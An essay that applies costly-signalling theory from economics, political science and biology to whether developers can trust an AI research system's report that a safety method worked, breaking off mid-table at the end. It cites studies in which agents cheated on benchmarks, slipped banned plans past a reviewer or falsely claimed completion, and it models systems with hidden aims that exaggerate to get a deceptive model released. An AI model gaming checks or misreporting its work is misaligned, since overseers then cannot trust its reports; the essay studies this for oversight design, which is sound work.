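# Costly effort as a signal of credibility, and whether AI systems can bear its costs

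## Why a listener who cannot check a claim might look for a cost

People often judge a claim by what it cost to make. An employer gives weight to a degree partly because it takes years of work, and a politician may listen more closely to a constituent who travelled to the capital than to one who clicked on a petition. Economists and political scientists call an observable action a costly signal when its cost makes it worth taking for some kinds of speaker but not for others. Their theories, which go back at least to the 1970s, describe when a listener can safely infer something from the cost. The speakers in those theories are people, but AI systems now write research reports too, including some about the safety of other AI systems. Readers often have no good way to check these reports.

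Suppose a company finds that one of its AI models sometimes deceives users, and it asks an AI research system to fix the problem. Some days later, the system reports that a new training method has removed the tendency to deceive. The company's researchers understand this claim but cannot verify it. They can accept the report and release the retrained model, or reject it and hold the model back.

A language model is a program that reads text and continues it. It reads and writes in tokens, each about a word or part of one, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. Many models write at length before they give a final answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, and users may see all of it, a summary, or nothing. The developer is the company that trains the system and usually runs it. An AI research system is a language model with tools attached, so the text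 it writes can start a web search, run an experiment or train another model.

The case is invented, but it is close to a real study. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to find training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception. Each agent surveyed the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score on public benchmarks. On all ten problems, the model trained with the top-scoring method also did better than the original model on a test the agents had never seen.

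This work is about as easy to check as such work gets, but the checks still have gaps. The researchers acknowledge that the benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves once people use it. The agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for anyone to inspect by rerunning them. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of these (2.4%). In most cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by luck, but in eight it had tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer. None of the flagged methods appeared in the reported results. But the final reviewer of suspicious cases was Claude Opus 4.8 again, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that monitors of this kind could recognise.

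Other safety claims are much harder to check. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an honesty test on a weak model implies about a strong one. They argue that even without sabotage, AI-written research will contain errors that human reviewers tend to miss, because training on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice. An AI's statement that it has finished the work is also weak evidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed completion in 29% of samples.

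### When talk is cheap

The research system uses about as many tokens to write that the method worked as to write that it failed. Game theorists call a message cheap talk when sending it costs the same, usually nothing, whether it is true or false.

Cheap talk is sometimes useful. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which can give her a demanding or an undemanding job. In the version where their interests align, the undemanding job would bore an able Sally, the demanding one would overwhelm a less able Sally, and Rayco wants to avoid both mismatches. Sally can just tell Rayco how able she is. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would land her in the wrong job.

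Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. Both kinds of Sally will claim high ability, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It still thinks high and low ability are equally likely, and with the payoffs that Farrell and Rabin assign, it does best to offer everyone the undemanding job. This is especially bad for the able Sally, who is telling the truth but can't say anything that the other Sally couldn't also say.

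Little (2023), in *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, proves a general version of this result. Suppose the speaker wants only to get the listener to act, whatever the truth, and can send any message for free. If some message made the listener more willing to act, speakers with bad news would send it too, so it would carry no information. A rational listener's beliefs, averaged over the messages they might hear, must also equal the belief they held before. So if the company's researchers think 60% of such methods work, and the system reports success every time, they should still think the chance is 60% after reading the report.

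If an AI system would have written the same sentence whether or not it was true, the sentence doesn't help a listener judge whether it is true. It matters little here whether the system wants its report accepted or training has favoured reports that people accept.

Many cases fall between Sally's two situations, and Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, were early to analyse them. Their speaker knows the value of some quantity and, in the standard version, would like the listener to act as if it were a bit higher. The listener then can't rely on precise reports, but can sometimes rely on vague ones that give only the range the value falls in. In an example from Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, the true value is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the speaker would like the listener to act as if it were 3/16 higher. A speaker who sees 0 will not admit it, because claiming 1/4,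 if believed, misses his target by 1/16, while honesty misses it by 3/16. If he can report only "low" or "high", calling a low value high may overshoot his target by too much to be worthwhile, depending on how likely the four values were to begin with. By the same reasoning, an AI system with a mild lean towards good news might be believable on whether a method had a large or negligible effect, but not on the exact size.

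A listener can also believe a comparison when he would not believe an absolute claim. Wolitzky describes a seller who has two goods, wants only to sell one of them, no matter which, and truthfully tells the buyer which is better. In his example the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains too. The research system might likewise be believed about which of its two methods is better. That would be useful, but the company most needs to know whether either method is good enough. Wolitzky also doubts how robust such equilibria are, since the speaker tells the truth only because he is indifferent between the two messages, and any slight preference could change what he says.

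People are more honest than these models assume. Farrell and Rabin mention bargaining experiments in which subjects who could talk did better than the theoretical maximum, and they take this as a sign that some people tell the truth despite incentives to lie. A listener who knows the speaker is such a person can worry less about being deceived. The company's researchers would first need grounds for thinking this about their system, and its own assurances can't provide them because those are also cheap talk.

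### A listener who has to guess at the speaker's interests

Rayco knows what Sally wants, but the company's researchers don't know how closely their system's reports align with their own interests, or how much information the system has about its own results. The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins studied legislators and voters in roughly this position. The legislators must accept or reject proposals from better-informed experts, and the voters take advice from strangers.

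*Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out the basic model from the 1998 book. A listener must choose between two options, unsure which is better for her, whether the speaker knows which is better, and whether the speaker's interests agree with hers. She assigns a probability to each of these uncertainties. The speaker says "better" or "worse" and is free to lie.

Lupia's model has only one equilibrium, apart from those in which the listener ignores the speaker or the two have swapped the meanings of the words. In it, a speaker who knows the truth tells it if he shares the listener's interests and lies if their interests conflict. A speaker who does not know the truth says whatever he expects will get him the outcome he prefers. The listener cannot tell these speakers apart, and she believes what she hears. Lupia shows that this equilibrium exists only if the probability of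 common interests is above one half and the probability that the speaker knows the truth is above zero.

Simple arithmetic explains the threshold of one half. Suppose the researchers start at even odds that the method works, and the system can determine with certainty whether it does. Suppose also that the system tells the truth if it shares the researchers' interests and lies otherwise. If the chance of common interests is 0.9, a report of success is true with probability 0.9. If that chance is 0.5, the report leaves the researchers at even odds. Below 0.5, they would do better to believe the opposite of the report, but a speaker who foresaw this would change the report.

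Whether a report is right also depends on what the system knows. If the chance of common interests stays at 0.9, but the system has only an even chance of knowing whether its method works and reports success whenever it doesn't know, a report of success is right about 63% of the time.

Even when both thresholds are cleared, whether the listener should act also depends on her starting belief and the stakes of her decision. If wrongly releasing a deceptive model would do nine times as much harm as rightly releasing a sound one would do good, the researchers should be at least 90% sure the model is sound before releasing it. If they start from even odds and the system certainly knows whether the model is sound, the chance that the system shares their interests would need to be at least 90%.

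The model's conflicting speaker wants the listener to choose wrongly, so he runs down good options as well as praising bad ones. This fits the AI case badly, because the more natural worry about a research system is that it reports success whatever the result. A report from such a system can be evidence of success even when the chance that the system is honest is below one half. If that chance is one in five, a report of success still moves the researchers from 50% to about 56%. But this changes little in practice, because to reach 90% they would need the chance of honesty to be about 0.89, nearly as high as before.

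Some evidence suggests that people use the two cues in the model. Lupia describes a telephone survey of 1,464 people in which most respondents heard that a talk show host, either Rush Limbaugh or Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending money on prisons. Lupia concludes that a host's influence depended on how much respondents thought he knew and how often they thought they agreed with him, and that these perceptions mattered more fundamentally than shared ideology. This is evidence about whom people believe, but whether they are right to do so depends, as Lupia notes, on whether their perceptions are correct. So far, people have little basis for their perceptions of an AI system's knowledge and interests.

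### Four conditions, and why the cost stands out

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Who Controls?*, identify four conditions under which a listener can learn from an informed speaker: common interests, a cost that the speaker visibly bears to act or speak, a threat of verification, and a penalty for lying, which is a cost that falls only on false statements. Any one of these is sufficient if it is strong enough, so a listener who can't establish common interests can still learn something if the right institutions are in place. If they aren't, she may be able to build them.

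The conditions apply to speakers who are already informed. A penalty for lying gives a speaker reason to say what he believes, but it doesn't correct him if he is sincerely wrong. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of failure, in which nobody lies but the safety assessment is still mistaken.

Even if the system does know whether its method works, the conditions are hard to meet. They require common interests, which are in doubt, and a developer that could demonstrate them would have solved much of the original problem.

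We assume that the researchers can verify claims only weakly, and the obvious ways to strengthen verification are expensive or circular. They could redo the work themselves, but Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150, so a company that checks everything by hand gives up much of the reason for using agents. They could ask another AI system for a second opinion, but Lupia and McCubbins point out that relying on a third party recreates the problem, since the third party may also have reasons to mislead. Bowkis and colleagues also stress that AI systems with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or similar training data are likely to make the same mistakes. Their agreement is therefore worth less than the agreement of two independent experts.

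No one can penalize a lie until someone discovers that the statement was false. In the company's case, that discovery may come only after release, when the harm has happened.

A cost that the speaker bears in order to speak demands much less of the listener. She has to see that he bore it, and roughly how large it was. She doesn't need to know his motives in advance or learn the truth afterwards, so she has all the information she needs when she must decide. This has obvious appeal for readers in the company's position, and AI systems produce plenty that looks like such a cost, such as long reasoning traces and hours of computing. However, Lupia and McCubbins claim only that the listener can learn something from such a cost about how much the outcome is worth to whoever bore it, whereas the company's researchers were asking about the method.

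## What paying to speak reveals about the speaker

Suppose a government agency has to spend $100 to put a proposal before a legislature. The agency knows what the proposal would do, but the legislators don't. Lupia and McCubbins use an example like this to show what the legislators can learn from the spending alone. If the agency pays, they can infer that the proposal is worth at least $100 more to it than the existing policy, because otherwise paying would leave it worse off.

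A speaker's stake is how much better off he is if the listener accepts his claim than if she rejects it. The legislators can therefore infer from the $100 payment that the agency's stake is at least that large, but not whether the proposal is good for anyone else.

Lupia and McCubbins think legislators get information of this kind all the time, because drafting bills, holding hearings and writing reports all take time and money. In many countries, funding a new programme takes more work than getting more money for an existing one, since the legislature has to authorize it separately. An agency that goes to this trouble gives legislators some idea of its spending priorities.

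### The rule for paying

The agency might pay and still lose the vote, so a more general rule has to include its chance of winning. A speaker will pay a cost c only if c is no more than his stake multiplied by how much paying raises the chance of acceptance.

If paying raises the proposal's chance of passing from zero to 100%, the agency pays if its stake is at least $100. If paying raises the chance from zero to only 25%, the agency needs a stake of at least $400. The chance can never rise by more than 100 percentage points, so legislators who see the agency pay can safely infer a stake of at least $100. If they knew how the agency rated its chances, they could often infer a higher minimum.

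Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, gave an earlier and more formal version of the $100 example. He modelled ballot measures, where someone pays to put a new policy to a public vote. Lupia notes that the average successful sponsor in California spent $755,000 just to qualify for the November 1988 ballot. The sponsor in his model knows how everyone will vote, so he pays only when he will win and the win is worth more than the cost.

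The sponsor also cares only about which policy results, whereas real speakers often get something else for their money. If a politician values the publicity from a ballot measure at $70, he might pay $100 to propose a policy that is worth only $30 to him. His payment then doesn't show that the policy is worth at least $100 to him, and neither does a payment that someone else secretly refunds. To use the rule, the listener has to know what the speaker himself gave up, minus anything he got back for speaking.

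### Size without direction

Legislators and voters care about a sponsor's stake because they can use it to infer how big a change he is proposing. In Lupia's model, policies lie along a line, and each person prefers policies closer to their favourite point.

Suppose the policy is a tax rate between 0 and 100, the current rate is 50, and each point of distance from the sponsor's favourite rate costs him $10. A sponsor who pays $100 to speak must want to move the rate by at least 10 points. Voters who see him pay can infer that he is proposing either 40 or less or 60 or more, but not which.

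Some voters can tell from the payment alone that the proposal is bad for them. A voter whose favourite rate is 52 is 2 points from the current rate and at least 8 points from anything the sponsor could be proposing, so she should vote no. Lupia proves that this holds for every voter close enough to the current policy, which here means anyone whose favourite rate is between 45 and 55.

A voter whose favourite rate is 70 has a harder choice. She would like a rate of 65 and dislike a rate of 35, and a sponsor of either could have paid the $100 fee. But if the fee rises to $400, a sponsor who pays it must want to move the rate by at least 40 points, to 10 or less or to 90 or more. None of those rates is better for her than 50, so she should vote no as well.

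Lupia also tested the model in laboratory elections. When sponsors could propose for free, 67% of votes matched what the voter should have chosen with full information, compared with 73% when proposing was costly. The option that a fully informed majority would have preferred won 55% of elections when proposing was free and 86% when it was costly.

Outcomes improved much more than voting did, and part of that improvement probably has a different cause. Lupia reports 246 votes in 40 elections where proposing was free but only 289 in 80 where it was costly, which suggests that in many rounds nobody paid and no vote took place. In his model, the status quo counts as the right outcome whenever nobody challenges it. So the cost may have helped mostly by discouraging proposals, and less through what voters inferred when someone did pay.

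### From payment to confidence

The sponsor and the agency both know exactly what their proposals would do. Many speakers are less sure, and a listener may want to know how sure they are. She can sometimes infer this from a payment too, but the inference requires different assumptions.

Suppose an engineer asks a firm to adopt her design. She has to spend c on a prototype before the firm will consider it. This is a sunk cost, meaning she won't get the money back whether or not the design works. If the firm adopts the design, she gains G in royalties if it works and nothing if it fails. Assume the firm will adopt the design if and only if she builds the prototype.

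If p is the probability she gives to the design working, she expects to gain p × G and to pay c. Building the prototype is worthwhile when

p × G ≥ c, or equivalently p ≥ c/G.

If a prototype costs $800 and a successful design would earn $1,000 in royalties, an inventor needs to be at least 80% confident that her design will succeed before building one. At 70%, her expected royalties would be $700, which is $100 less than the prototype costs, so she would keep the design to herself. A firm that knows both amounts can infer from the prototype that she is at least 80% confident.

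Now suppose the royalties are $4,000. The same $800 prototype is worth building even if she is only 20% confident. The firm sees the same prototype but can infer much less from it. If the firm wrongly believed the royalties were $1,000, it would mistake a long shot for a design she was fairly sure of.

So the firm has to know G, or at least an upper limit on it. The firm can't learn that limit from the payment, which shows only that p × G is at least $800. That is true both of an engineer who is certain of gaining $800 and of one who sees a 1% chance of gaining $80,000.

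The inference also depends on someone eventually finding out whether the design works, because that determines whether the engineer gets her royalties. The firm doesn't need to check the design before adopting it, but when the engineer decides whether to pay, she has to expect that using the design will show whether it works.

### A speaker who gains from being believed

If the firm instead pays the engineer $1,000 when it adopts the design, and she keeps the money even if the design fails, she will build the $800 prototype whether she is 90% confident, 10% confident, or sure the design is useless. The firm learns that adoption is worth at least $800 to her, but it doesn't learn how confident she is that the design will work.

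Many cases fall in between. Let A be the speaker's gain when the listener accepts a true claim, and B the gain when she accepts a false one. If A is larger than B, the speaker pays when

p ≥ (c − B)/(A − B).

If the engineer gets $1,000 for a design that works and $500 for one that fails, building the $800 prototype shows that she is at least 60% confident that the design will work, compared with 80% when failure earned her nothing. Once a failed design earns her $800 or more, she will build the prototype even if she is sure the design will fail.

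The firm might still learn something indirectly if engineers with more to gain also test their designs more carefully, so that a large stake tends to go with a good design. But the firm would have to establish that separately. Lupia's voters also rely on a connection, between the sponsor's stake and the size of the change, but the model provides it for them.

Lupia and McCubbins give another example of how a fee for speaking differs from a penalty for lying. An adviser knows which of two proposals, X or Y, is before a legislature. He is $8 better off if the legislature accepts X than if it rejects it, and $13 better off if it accepts Y. If he faces a $10 penalty for lying, he won't praise a bad version of X, because the lie would cost more than it earns. He will still praise a bad version of Y. So when legislators hear praise, they can infer that it is either true or a lie worth more than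 $10 to the adviser.

If a $10 fee for saying anything at all replaces the penalty, the adviser stays silent about X even when X is good, and praises Y even when Y is bad. The legislators can infer that his stake is at least $10, but the fee gives them no reason to think his praise is true.

### Whether a large enough cost is enough for trust

Lupia and McCubbins write that a listener can learn from a speaker whose costs are relatively large. But she may learn that she should reject the proposal, like the voter who was undecided when the fee was $100 and had good reason to vote no when it was $400. By their reasoning, she can infer the minimum the speaker has at stake from what he paid. A higher cost raises that minimum, but no matter how high it is, it doesn't show that his interests match hers or that his claim is true.

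A higher cost works better as a signal when the speaker gains only from true claims, but even then it can backfire. Suppose a firm can't tell apart two equally large groups of engineers, one that would earn $1,000 from a successful design and one that would earn $4,000. In both groups, confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If a prototype costs an engineer $800, building one is worthwhile for low earners who are at least 80% confident, a fifth of their group, and for high earners who are at least 20% confident, four fifths of theirs. The builders' average confidence is 66%.

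If the cost rises to $1,000, the low earners drop out unless they are completely certain. The high earners now need to be only 25% confident, and the average confidence of those who still pay falls to about 63%. The higher cost gives the firm slightly weaker evidence because it drives away the people who had been most confident.

The average rises again as the cost goes up, and reaches 90% at $3,200. So a large enough cost can show confidence if the firm knows that nobody earns more than $4,000, and that nobody earns anything from a failed design. But at $3,200 the low earners never come forward, even with designs they know will work, and neither do four fifths of the high earners. And if a few engineers could earn $100,000, a $3,200 prototype would show only that its builder was at least 3.2% confident.

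In *The Democratic Dilemma*, the listener is uncertain about the speaker's knowledge and interests, and a cost can also be relevant to both. In Lupia's presentation of the models, costly effort means that the speaker must pay a positive cost to say anything. The cost is therefore the same whether the speaker tells the truth or lies, and whether he shares the listener's interests or opposes them.

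In the earlier case, the company's researchers gave the method a 50% chance of working, and their AI system had a 90% chance of sharing their interests and a 50% chance of knowing whether it worked. When reporting was free, a report of success was right about 63% of the time.

Now suppose that reporting success costs a system 800, in whatever units it values, and that the company releases the model only if the system pays to make that report. A system that shares the researchers' interests gains 1,000 if a sound model is released and loses 1,000 if a deceptive one is. For a system with opposed interests, these payoffs are reversed. A system that doesn't know whether the method works expects its gains and losses from a release to cancel out, so it won't pay. Only systems that know the answer will pay to report success, and their reports are right 90% of the time.

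The cost here has filtered out the systems that were guessing, but not those with opposed interests, which would also accept a cost of 800 to gain 1,000. If the chance of shared interests were 50%, a report of success would be right half the time. Raising the cost wouldn't help, and above 1,000 no system would report at all.

This result also depends on the system caring whether the released model is sound. If the system gains 1,000 from any release, it will pay whether it knows that the method works, knows that it fails, or has no idea.

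### What the company could infer from a paid report

Suppose the company gives its research system a budget for experiments, and the system must give up 800 units of it to submit a report. It is hard to say whether an AI system can really lose anything this way, but assume for now that it can, and that it aims to keep as much of the budget as possible.

If the system pays, the researchers can infer that acceptance is worth at least 800 units to it. This isn't very reassuring, because they were already worried that the system wanted its report accepted whatever the result, and a system that gains more from acceptance has more reason to exaggerate. A human employee who stakes a month's salary on a project may impress his manager, but partly because the manager already knows that the employee will suffer if the project fails.

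To learn how confident the system is, the company could promise it 1,000 units only if the retrained model still shows no deception after six months of use. The researchers need to be 90% sure before they release the model, so they might set the cost of reporting at 900 units. If the system values the reward at exactly 1,000 units and gains nothing else from acceptance, it will pay only if it is at least 90% confident.

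The researchers can't easily check either condition. Perhaps training has also led the system to value acceptance for its own sake, at another 500 units. Then acceptance is worth 1,500 to it if the method works and 500 if it doesn't, so it will pay the 900 when it is only 40% confident that the method works. The company would see the same payment and report. Lupia's voters are uncertain which policy the sponsor wants, but they know how much he dislikes policies further from his favourite. The company's researchers don't know even this much about their system.

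Even if the researchers get the payoffs right, the threshold applies to the probability that the system assigns to its claim, and that probability can be wrong. If only 60% of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true, its willingness to pay should leave the researchers about 60% sure. They could estimate how often such claims are true from its record on checked claims, but that record may be a poor guide to safety claims that are harder to check.

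Researchers need to know less about a system to learn from comparing several of its reports, because they don't need to know how much it values the reward. Suppose the system has tested methods A and B, and the cost of reporting and the possible gains are the same for both. If the system pays to report that A works but doesn't pay to report that B does, it must be more confident in A. The researchers could use this to decide which method to examine first. A system that gained only from acceptance would pay for both reports or for neither. Paying for only one is therefore some evidence that the system cares whether its claims are true, as long as the researchers have good reason to think it would gain equally from having either report accepted.

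## When a cost separates true claims from false ones

A speaker who takes on a cost to support a claim shows the listener that he wants it accepted. To infer that the claim is true, she also needs a reason to think that a speaker with a false claim would not have taken on the same cost. Economists say that a signal separates the two kinds of speaker when those with true claims send it and those with false claims don't.

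The economist Michael Spence worked out when this happens in a 1973 paper on the job market, as de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) explain in *Money talks?*. Employers in his model can't tell how productive an applicant will be, but they can see his education. Spence assumed that education doesn't make anyone more productive. Able applicants get it anyway because it earns them better wages, while less able applicants find studying so much harder that the wages don't make up for it. Employers can therefore learn something about an applicant's productivity from his education.

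Applied to claims, Spence's condition is that the signal must be worth its cost to a speaker whose claim is true but not to one whose claim is false. Whether the condition holds depends on how much each speaker gains if the claim is accepted and how much the signal costs each one.

### Two cases

Suppose acceptance is worth 10 to an honest speaker and 6 to a deceiver, and the listener will accept the claim only if the speaker bears a cost of 8. The honest speaker gains 2 by bearing it, but the deceiver would lose 2, so he stays silent. Any cost above 6 and below 10 has the same effect. If the cost were 5, both would bear it and the listener couldn't tell them apart, and if it were 11, neither would bear it.

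If we swap the values, acceptance is worth 6 to the honest speaker and 10 to the deceiver. A cost has to be at least 10 to deter the deceiver, but the honest speaker gives up at 6. At a cost of 8, only the deceiver would be willing to pay, so the listener should treat payment as a reason to reject the claim. But a deceiver who foresaw this would refuse to pay, so the listener can't treat refusal as a sign of honesty either. As long as both speakers face the same cost, no amount will deter the deceiver without also deterring the honest speaker.

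Requiring effort can deter an honest adviser more than one with a strong hidden aim. Suppose a consultant recommends a supplier to a company's board. If the board takes her advice, an honest consultant gets some satisfaction and perhaps repeat business, while one who secretly owns a large part of the supplier gets much more. If the board listens only to consultants who first put in 200 hours of unpaid work, the honest one is likely to give up first.

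The company's research system could be like the second consultant. If training has given it an aim that depends on the release of the deceptive model, acceptance of its report may be worth far more to it than to a system that only wants the report to be accurate. The honest system would then refuse any fee that the deceptive system refused.

Many false reports probably have more ordinary causes, such as a mild tendency to exaggerate, and a small cost could help with those. Suppose 100 systems are ready to report success. Sixty have methods that work and value acceptance at 6. Thirty have methods that don't work and value acceptance at 2, because they have a mild preference for looking good. The last ten also have methods that don't work, but they value acceptance at 10 because it serves a hidden aim.

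If reporting is free, 60% of the reports are true. At a cost of 4, the mild exaggerators stop reporting, and 86% of the remaining reports are true. But the share from systems with a hidden aim rises from 10% to 14%, and at a cost of 8 only those systems still report.

Deceivers don't always care more about being believed than honest speakers do. A whistleblower who risks her career may care far more than the manager who contradicts her. But a listener has to know whether the deceiver or the honest speaker would care more before interpreting costly effort, and can't learn this from the effort itself.

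The listener also has to check what the signal cost the speaker. In *Signaling with Costly Acquisition of Signals*, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2014) study a listener who must bear a cost to find out which signal the speaker sent. If she doesn't check, every speaker chooses the least costly signal, which leaves her no reason to check. They show that this outcome is very stable even when checking costs her very little. Readers who never check how much effort went into an AI system's reports could end up in the same position.

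### Burned money

So far, both speakers have faced the same costs, and those costs separated them only because the speakers had different things to gain. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks (2000) studied the purest version of such a cost, which economists call burned money. The speaker publicly destroys something of value, and nobody benefits. They added this option to Crawford and Sobel's model of a speaker who is tempted to exaggerate.

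de Haan and colleagues use a version in which the speaker knows a number between 0 and 10. The listener wants to choose an action equal to the number. Suppose the speaker wants her to choose an action 1 higher, and each of them loses the square of the distance between the action and their own target. In one equilibrium, the speaker reveals the number exactly by burning twice its value. He burns nothing if it is 0, 10 units if it is 5 and 20 if it is 10.

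Burning 8 units convinces the listener that the number is 4, and burning 10 convinces her that it is 5. A speaker who has seen a 5 would like her to choose 6, so moving her from 4 to 5 reduces his loss from 4 to 1, which is worth the extra 2 units. A speaker who has seen a 4 would like her to choose 5, so the same move reduces his loss from 1 to 0. That isn't worth 2 units, so he doesn't exaggerate, and the listener can believe him.

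This works only because the action the speaker wants from the listener depends on the true number. If he wanted her to choose 10 whatever the number was, each increase in her action would be worth the same to him whether he had seen a 4 or a 5, so burning money would reveal nothing about the number. The same applies to a research system whose goal is to have its method accepted regardless of the result.

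Burning money can also be so expensive that the speaker would rather tell the listener nothing. In the example, he burns 10 units on average and loses another 1 because the listener's action is always 1 below his target, for a total of 11. If he burned nothing and told her nothing, she would choose 5 every time and his average loss would be about 9.3. The listener would much prefer that he burn the money, since she then gets the number exactly right at no cost to herself.

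Austen-Smith and Banks found that the model has infinitely many equilibria. In some, the speaker uses only words, as if he couldn't burn money. In others, he uses only money, or he mixes the two, for example by using vague words for low numbers and burning money for high ones. We therefore can't tell from the model how much people will rely on words or on burning money.

### Whether honest signals have to be wasteful

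Biologists developed a similar idea, known as the handicap principle, to explain features such as the peacock's train. Amotz Zahavi proposed that the train is a reliable sign of quality because it is a burden that only a male in good condition can bear. The principle was controversial until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model of it, and he concluded that any trait that signals quality "must be a handicap".

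Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, argue that Grafen's own model doesn't support this conclusion. They agree that a stronger signal must cost a low-quality signaller more than a high-quality one, which economists already knew from Spence, but say it doesn't follow that the high-quality signaller has to waste anything. Számadó had earlier criticized the handicap principle along these lines with Dustin Penn. On this account, a signal stays honest because a low-quality signaller would lose more by sending it than he would gain. The high-quality signaller might send it for free, or even enjoy sending it. For example, a child who tells her parents about a good grade bears no cost, and they can usually believe her.

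Számadó and colleagues tested the two views on 196 students in Budapest. In each round, a signaller learned from the computer whether he was of high or low quality, then chose between a strong and a weak signal. A receiver saw the signal but not the quality, and decided whether to give him a prize worth 1,200 forints. All signallers wanted the prize, but the receiver did well only if she gave it to a high-quality signaller and withheld it from a low-quality one.

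The experimenters varied two things separately. The first was what a high-quality signaller paid for the strong signal, which was 100 forints, nothing, or minus 100 (they received 100 forints for sending it). The second was how much more the strong signal cost than the weak one. In some treatments the two signals cost the same, and in others the strong signal cost everyone 1,500 more. In the treatments that satisfied Spence's condition, it cost low-quality signallers 1,500 more but high-quality signallers only 200 more, so sending it to win 1,200 was profitable only for high-quality signallers.

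The difference in cost between high-quality and low-quality signallers affected honesty much more than the amount that high-quality signallers paid. Communication was very honest even when high-quality signallers received money for the strong signal, as long as choosing it over the weak signal cost low-quality signallers more. This is good evidence that honest signallers don't have to lose money. High-quality signallers still gave up 200 forints in that treatment, because the weak signal would have paid them 300 and the strong one paid only 100.

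What the speaker spent on a signal matters less to a listener than what the same signal would have cost him if his claim had been false. A cost that depends on the truth can separate honest speakers from deceivers even when a hidden aim makes acceptance worth more to the deceiver. Suppose acceptance is worth 6 to the honest speaker and 10 to the deceiver, and the signal is a demonstration that costs 4 to stage if the claim is true and 12 to fake if it is false. Only the honest speaker will stage it, because he gains 2 by doing so and the deceiver would lose 2.

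Some evidence is reliable because it is impossible or nearly impossible to fake. A tiger can scratch a tree only as high as it can reach, so high scratch marks show that a large tiger made them. Biologists call such a trait an index because the process that produces it ties it to what it indicates. Scratching takes the tiger almost no effort. A small tiger can't make high marks however much it would gain from them, whereas a deceiver could send a costly signal but chooses not to.

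A listener who has an index therefore needs to know how the trait comes about and whether there is another way to get it, such as a fallen log for the small tiger to stand on, but she doesn't need to know the speaker's stake. If the company's own software tests the retrained model and records the score where the research system can't alter it, that record is much closer to an index than the system's account of the score. The length of a system's reasoning could also be an index if harder problems take more text to solve.

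### Sunk and contingent costs

Political scientists have thought about these questions mostly in connection with war. A state that threatens to fight over territory may be bluffing. As *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) describes, James Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways to make such a threat believable. A state can sink costs that don't make fighting any more or less attractive later. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a cost only if it backs down when challenged. A leader does this by making a public promise that will embarrass him at home if he breaks it.

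For claims, the equivalent of tied hands is a contingent cost, which the speaker pays only if his claim is false. This cost can be raised without driving away honest speakers. In the example from Lupia and McCubbins, the $10 penalty stopped the adviser from telling a lie worth $8 to him, but not one worth $13. A $14 penalty would deter both lies, and an adviser who told the truth would still pay nothing. By contrast, a $14 fee for speaking would silence him even when his praise was true.

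A contingent cost also works where no fee does, when the deceiver gains more from acceptance than the honest speaker. If acceptance is worth 6 to the honest speaker and 10 to the deceiver, a penalty of 11 for false claims deters the deceiver without affecting the honest speaker. But this assumes that someone catches every false claim and never punishes a true one.

Suppose instead that a false claim leads to a penalty P with probability q, and a true claim wrongly leads to it with probability e. The deceiver stays silent if q × P is more than 10. The honest speaker still speaks if e × P is less than 6. Some penalty satisfies both conditions only if

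q/e > 10/6.

So a false claim has to be at least 1.7 times as likely as a true one to draw the penalty. If false claims are penalized 50% of the time and true ones 10%, any penalty between 20 and 60 works. If the rates are 15% and 10%, no penalty works, because it would have to be above 67 to deter the deceiver and below 60 to avoid deterring the honest speaker.

A strong hidden aim makes this harder but no longer impossible. If acceptance is worth 100 to the deceiver, its false claim must be about 17 times as likely to draw the penalty as an honest speaker's claim. This could be difficult even with a perfect check, because honest speakers make mistakes. If one in ten of an honest system's claims is wrong, and the company punishes wrong claims without knowing whether they were deliberate, a deceiver's false claim is only ten times as likely to draw the penalty. Any penalty large enough to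 stop the deceiver would also stop the honest system.

Contingent costs have another drawback. Fearon suggested that tying hands carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs, because a state that has made backing down harmful to itself may end up fighting. Contingent costs could cause a similar problem with claims, since a speaker who will be penalized if an error comes to light has an extra reason to hide it that a speaker whose costs are already sunk doesn't have.

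Real signals often combine several kinds of cost. Quek gives the example of the United States building a nuclear base in a country it has promised to defend. The money spent on construction is a sunk cost, and the money spent later to run the base is what he calls an installment cost. He also describes reducible costs, which a state pays in advance and recovers if it carries out its threat. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States evacuated the families of its personnel from its base at Guantanamo. This was a burden at the time, but it would have made a war less costly.

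### How people respond to costly threats

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran three experiments on sunk costs in which signallers could threaten receivers. He randomly made some signallers more willing to fight, and these signallers were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers gave way to the costly threats less often than signallers expected.

Quek's 2020 paper gives figures from two of these experiments, in which players earned money according to their choices. The costly threat cost 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, which, given the payoffs, should have separated resolved signallers from bluffers. A free threat deterred 51% of receivers online and 56% in the laboratory, and receivers were no more likely to give way when the threat was costly.

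One possible reason is that the cost was too small to impress anyone. Quek tested this with a survey of 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read about a country, X, that threatens war over a disputed territory, then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The kind and size of the cost varied between respondents. The average ratings were as follows.

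| Kind of cost | What respondents read | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | X has paid and can't recover the cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | X pays only if it doesn't carry out the threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
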